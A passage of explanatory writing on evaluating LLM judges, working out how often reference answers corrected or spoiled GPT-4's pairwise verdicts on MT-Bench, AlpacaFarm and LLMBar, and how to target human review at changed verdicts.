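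The counts also show how far to trust the gain. If a reference had no effect on accuracy, changes in either direction would be equally likely. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 would then occur less than 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 64 to 48 about 16% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues report how often adapted references changed GPT-4's verdicts, but not how often the change was from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Both shares can be calculated from the change rate and the gain in accuracy, if every verdict is either right or wrong and both figures come from the same judgments. If *d* is the share of verdicts that changed and *a* is the gain in accuracy, the reference corrected (*d* + *a*)/2 of the verdicts and changed (*d* − *a*)/2 from right to wrong.

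| Dataset | Pairs | Verdicts changed | Corrected | Spoiled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 1,284 | 8.1% | about 64 | about 40 | 1.8 points |
| AlpacaFarm | 501 | 22.8% | about 62 | about 52 | 2.0 points |
| LLMBar | 419 | 16.9% | about 49 | about 22 | 6.4 points |

The gains on MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm are almost equal, but the references changed nearly three times as large a share of verdicts on AlpacaFarm as on MT-Bench, and almost as many of the AlpacaFarm changes were for the worse as for the better. The AlpacaFarm gain could therefore easily be due to chance, while the LLMBar gain is unlikely to be.

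A judge can also be about equally accurate with two kinds of reference and still give different verdicts on many pairs. On LLMBar, GPT-4 scored 79.9% with its own answers as references and 79.0% with adapted references, but its verdicts differed on 16.2% of the pairs. By the same calculation, switching to the adapted references corrected about 32 verdicts and made about 36 correct ones wrong.

Some verdicts would change no matter what text the developer added. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges* controlled for this in small tests of 40 or 50 judgments each. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the reference changed at most 8% of the verdicts. Replacing the reference with one for another question changed 34% to 50% of verdicts on ASQA, but no more than 5% on TruthfulQA, where the judges could apparently rely on what they already knew. If a new reference changes no more verdicts than an irrelevant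 sentence does, the judge may hardly be using the reference.

Without human labels, a developer can see which verdicts changed but not which changes were improvements. The changed pairs are still good candidates for human review. On LLMBar, a person would have to read about 71 of the 419 pairs. If that person always agreed with the label, accuracy would rise from 79% to about 84%, because the review would correct the 22 verdicts that the reference made wrong. It would miss the remaining 66 or so errors, where GPT-4 chose the wrong output both with and without the reference.
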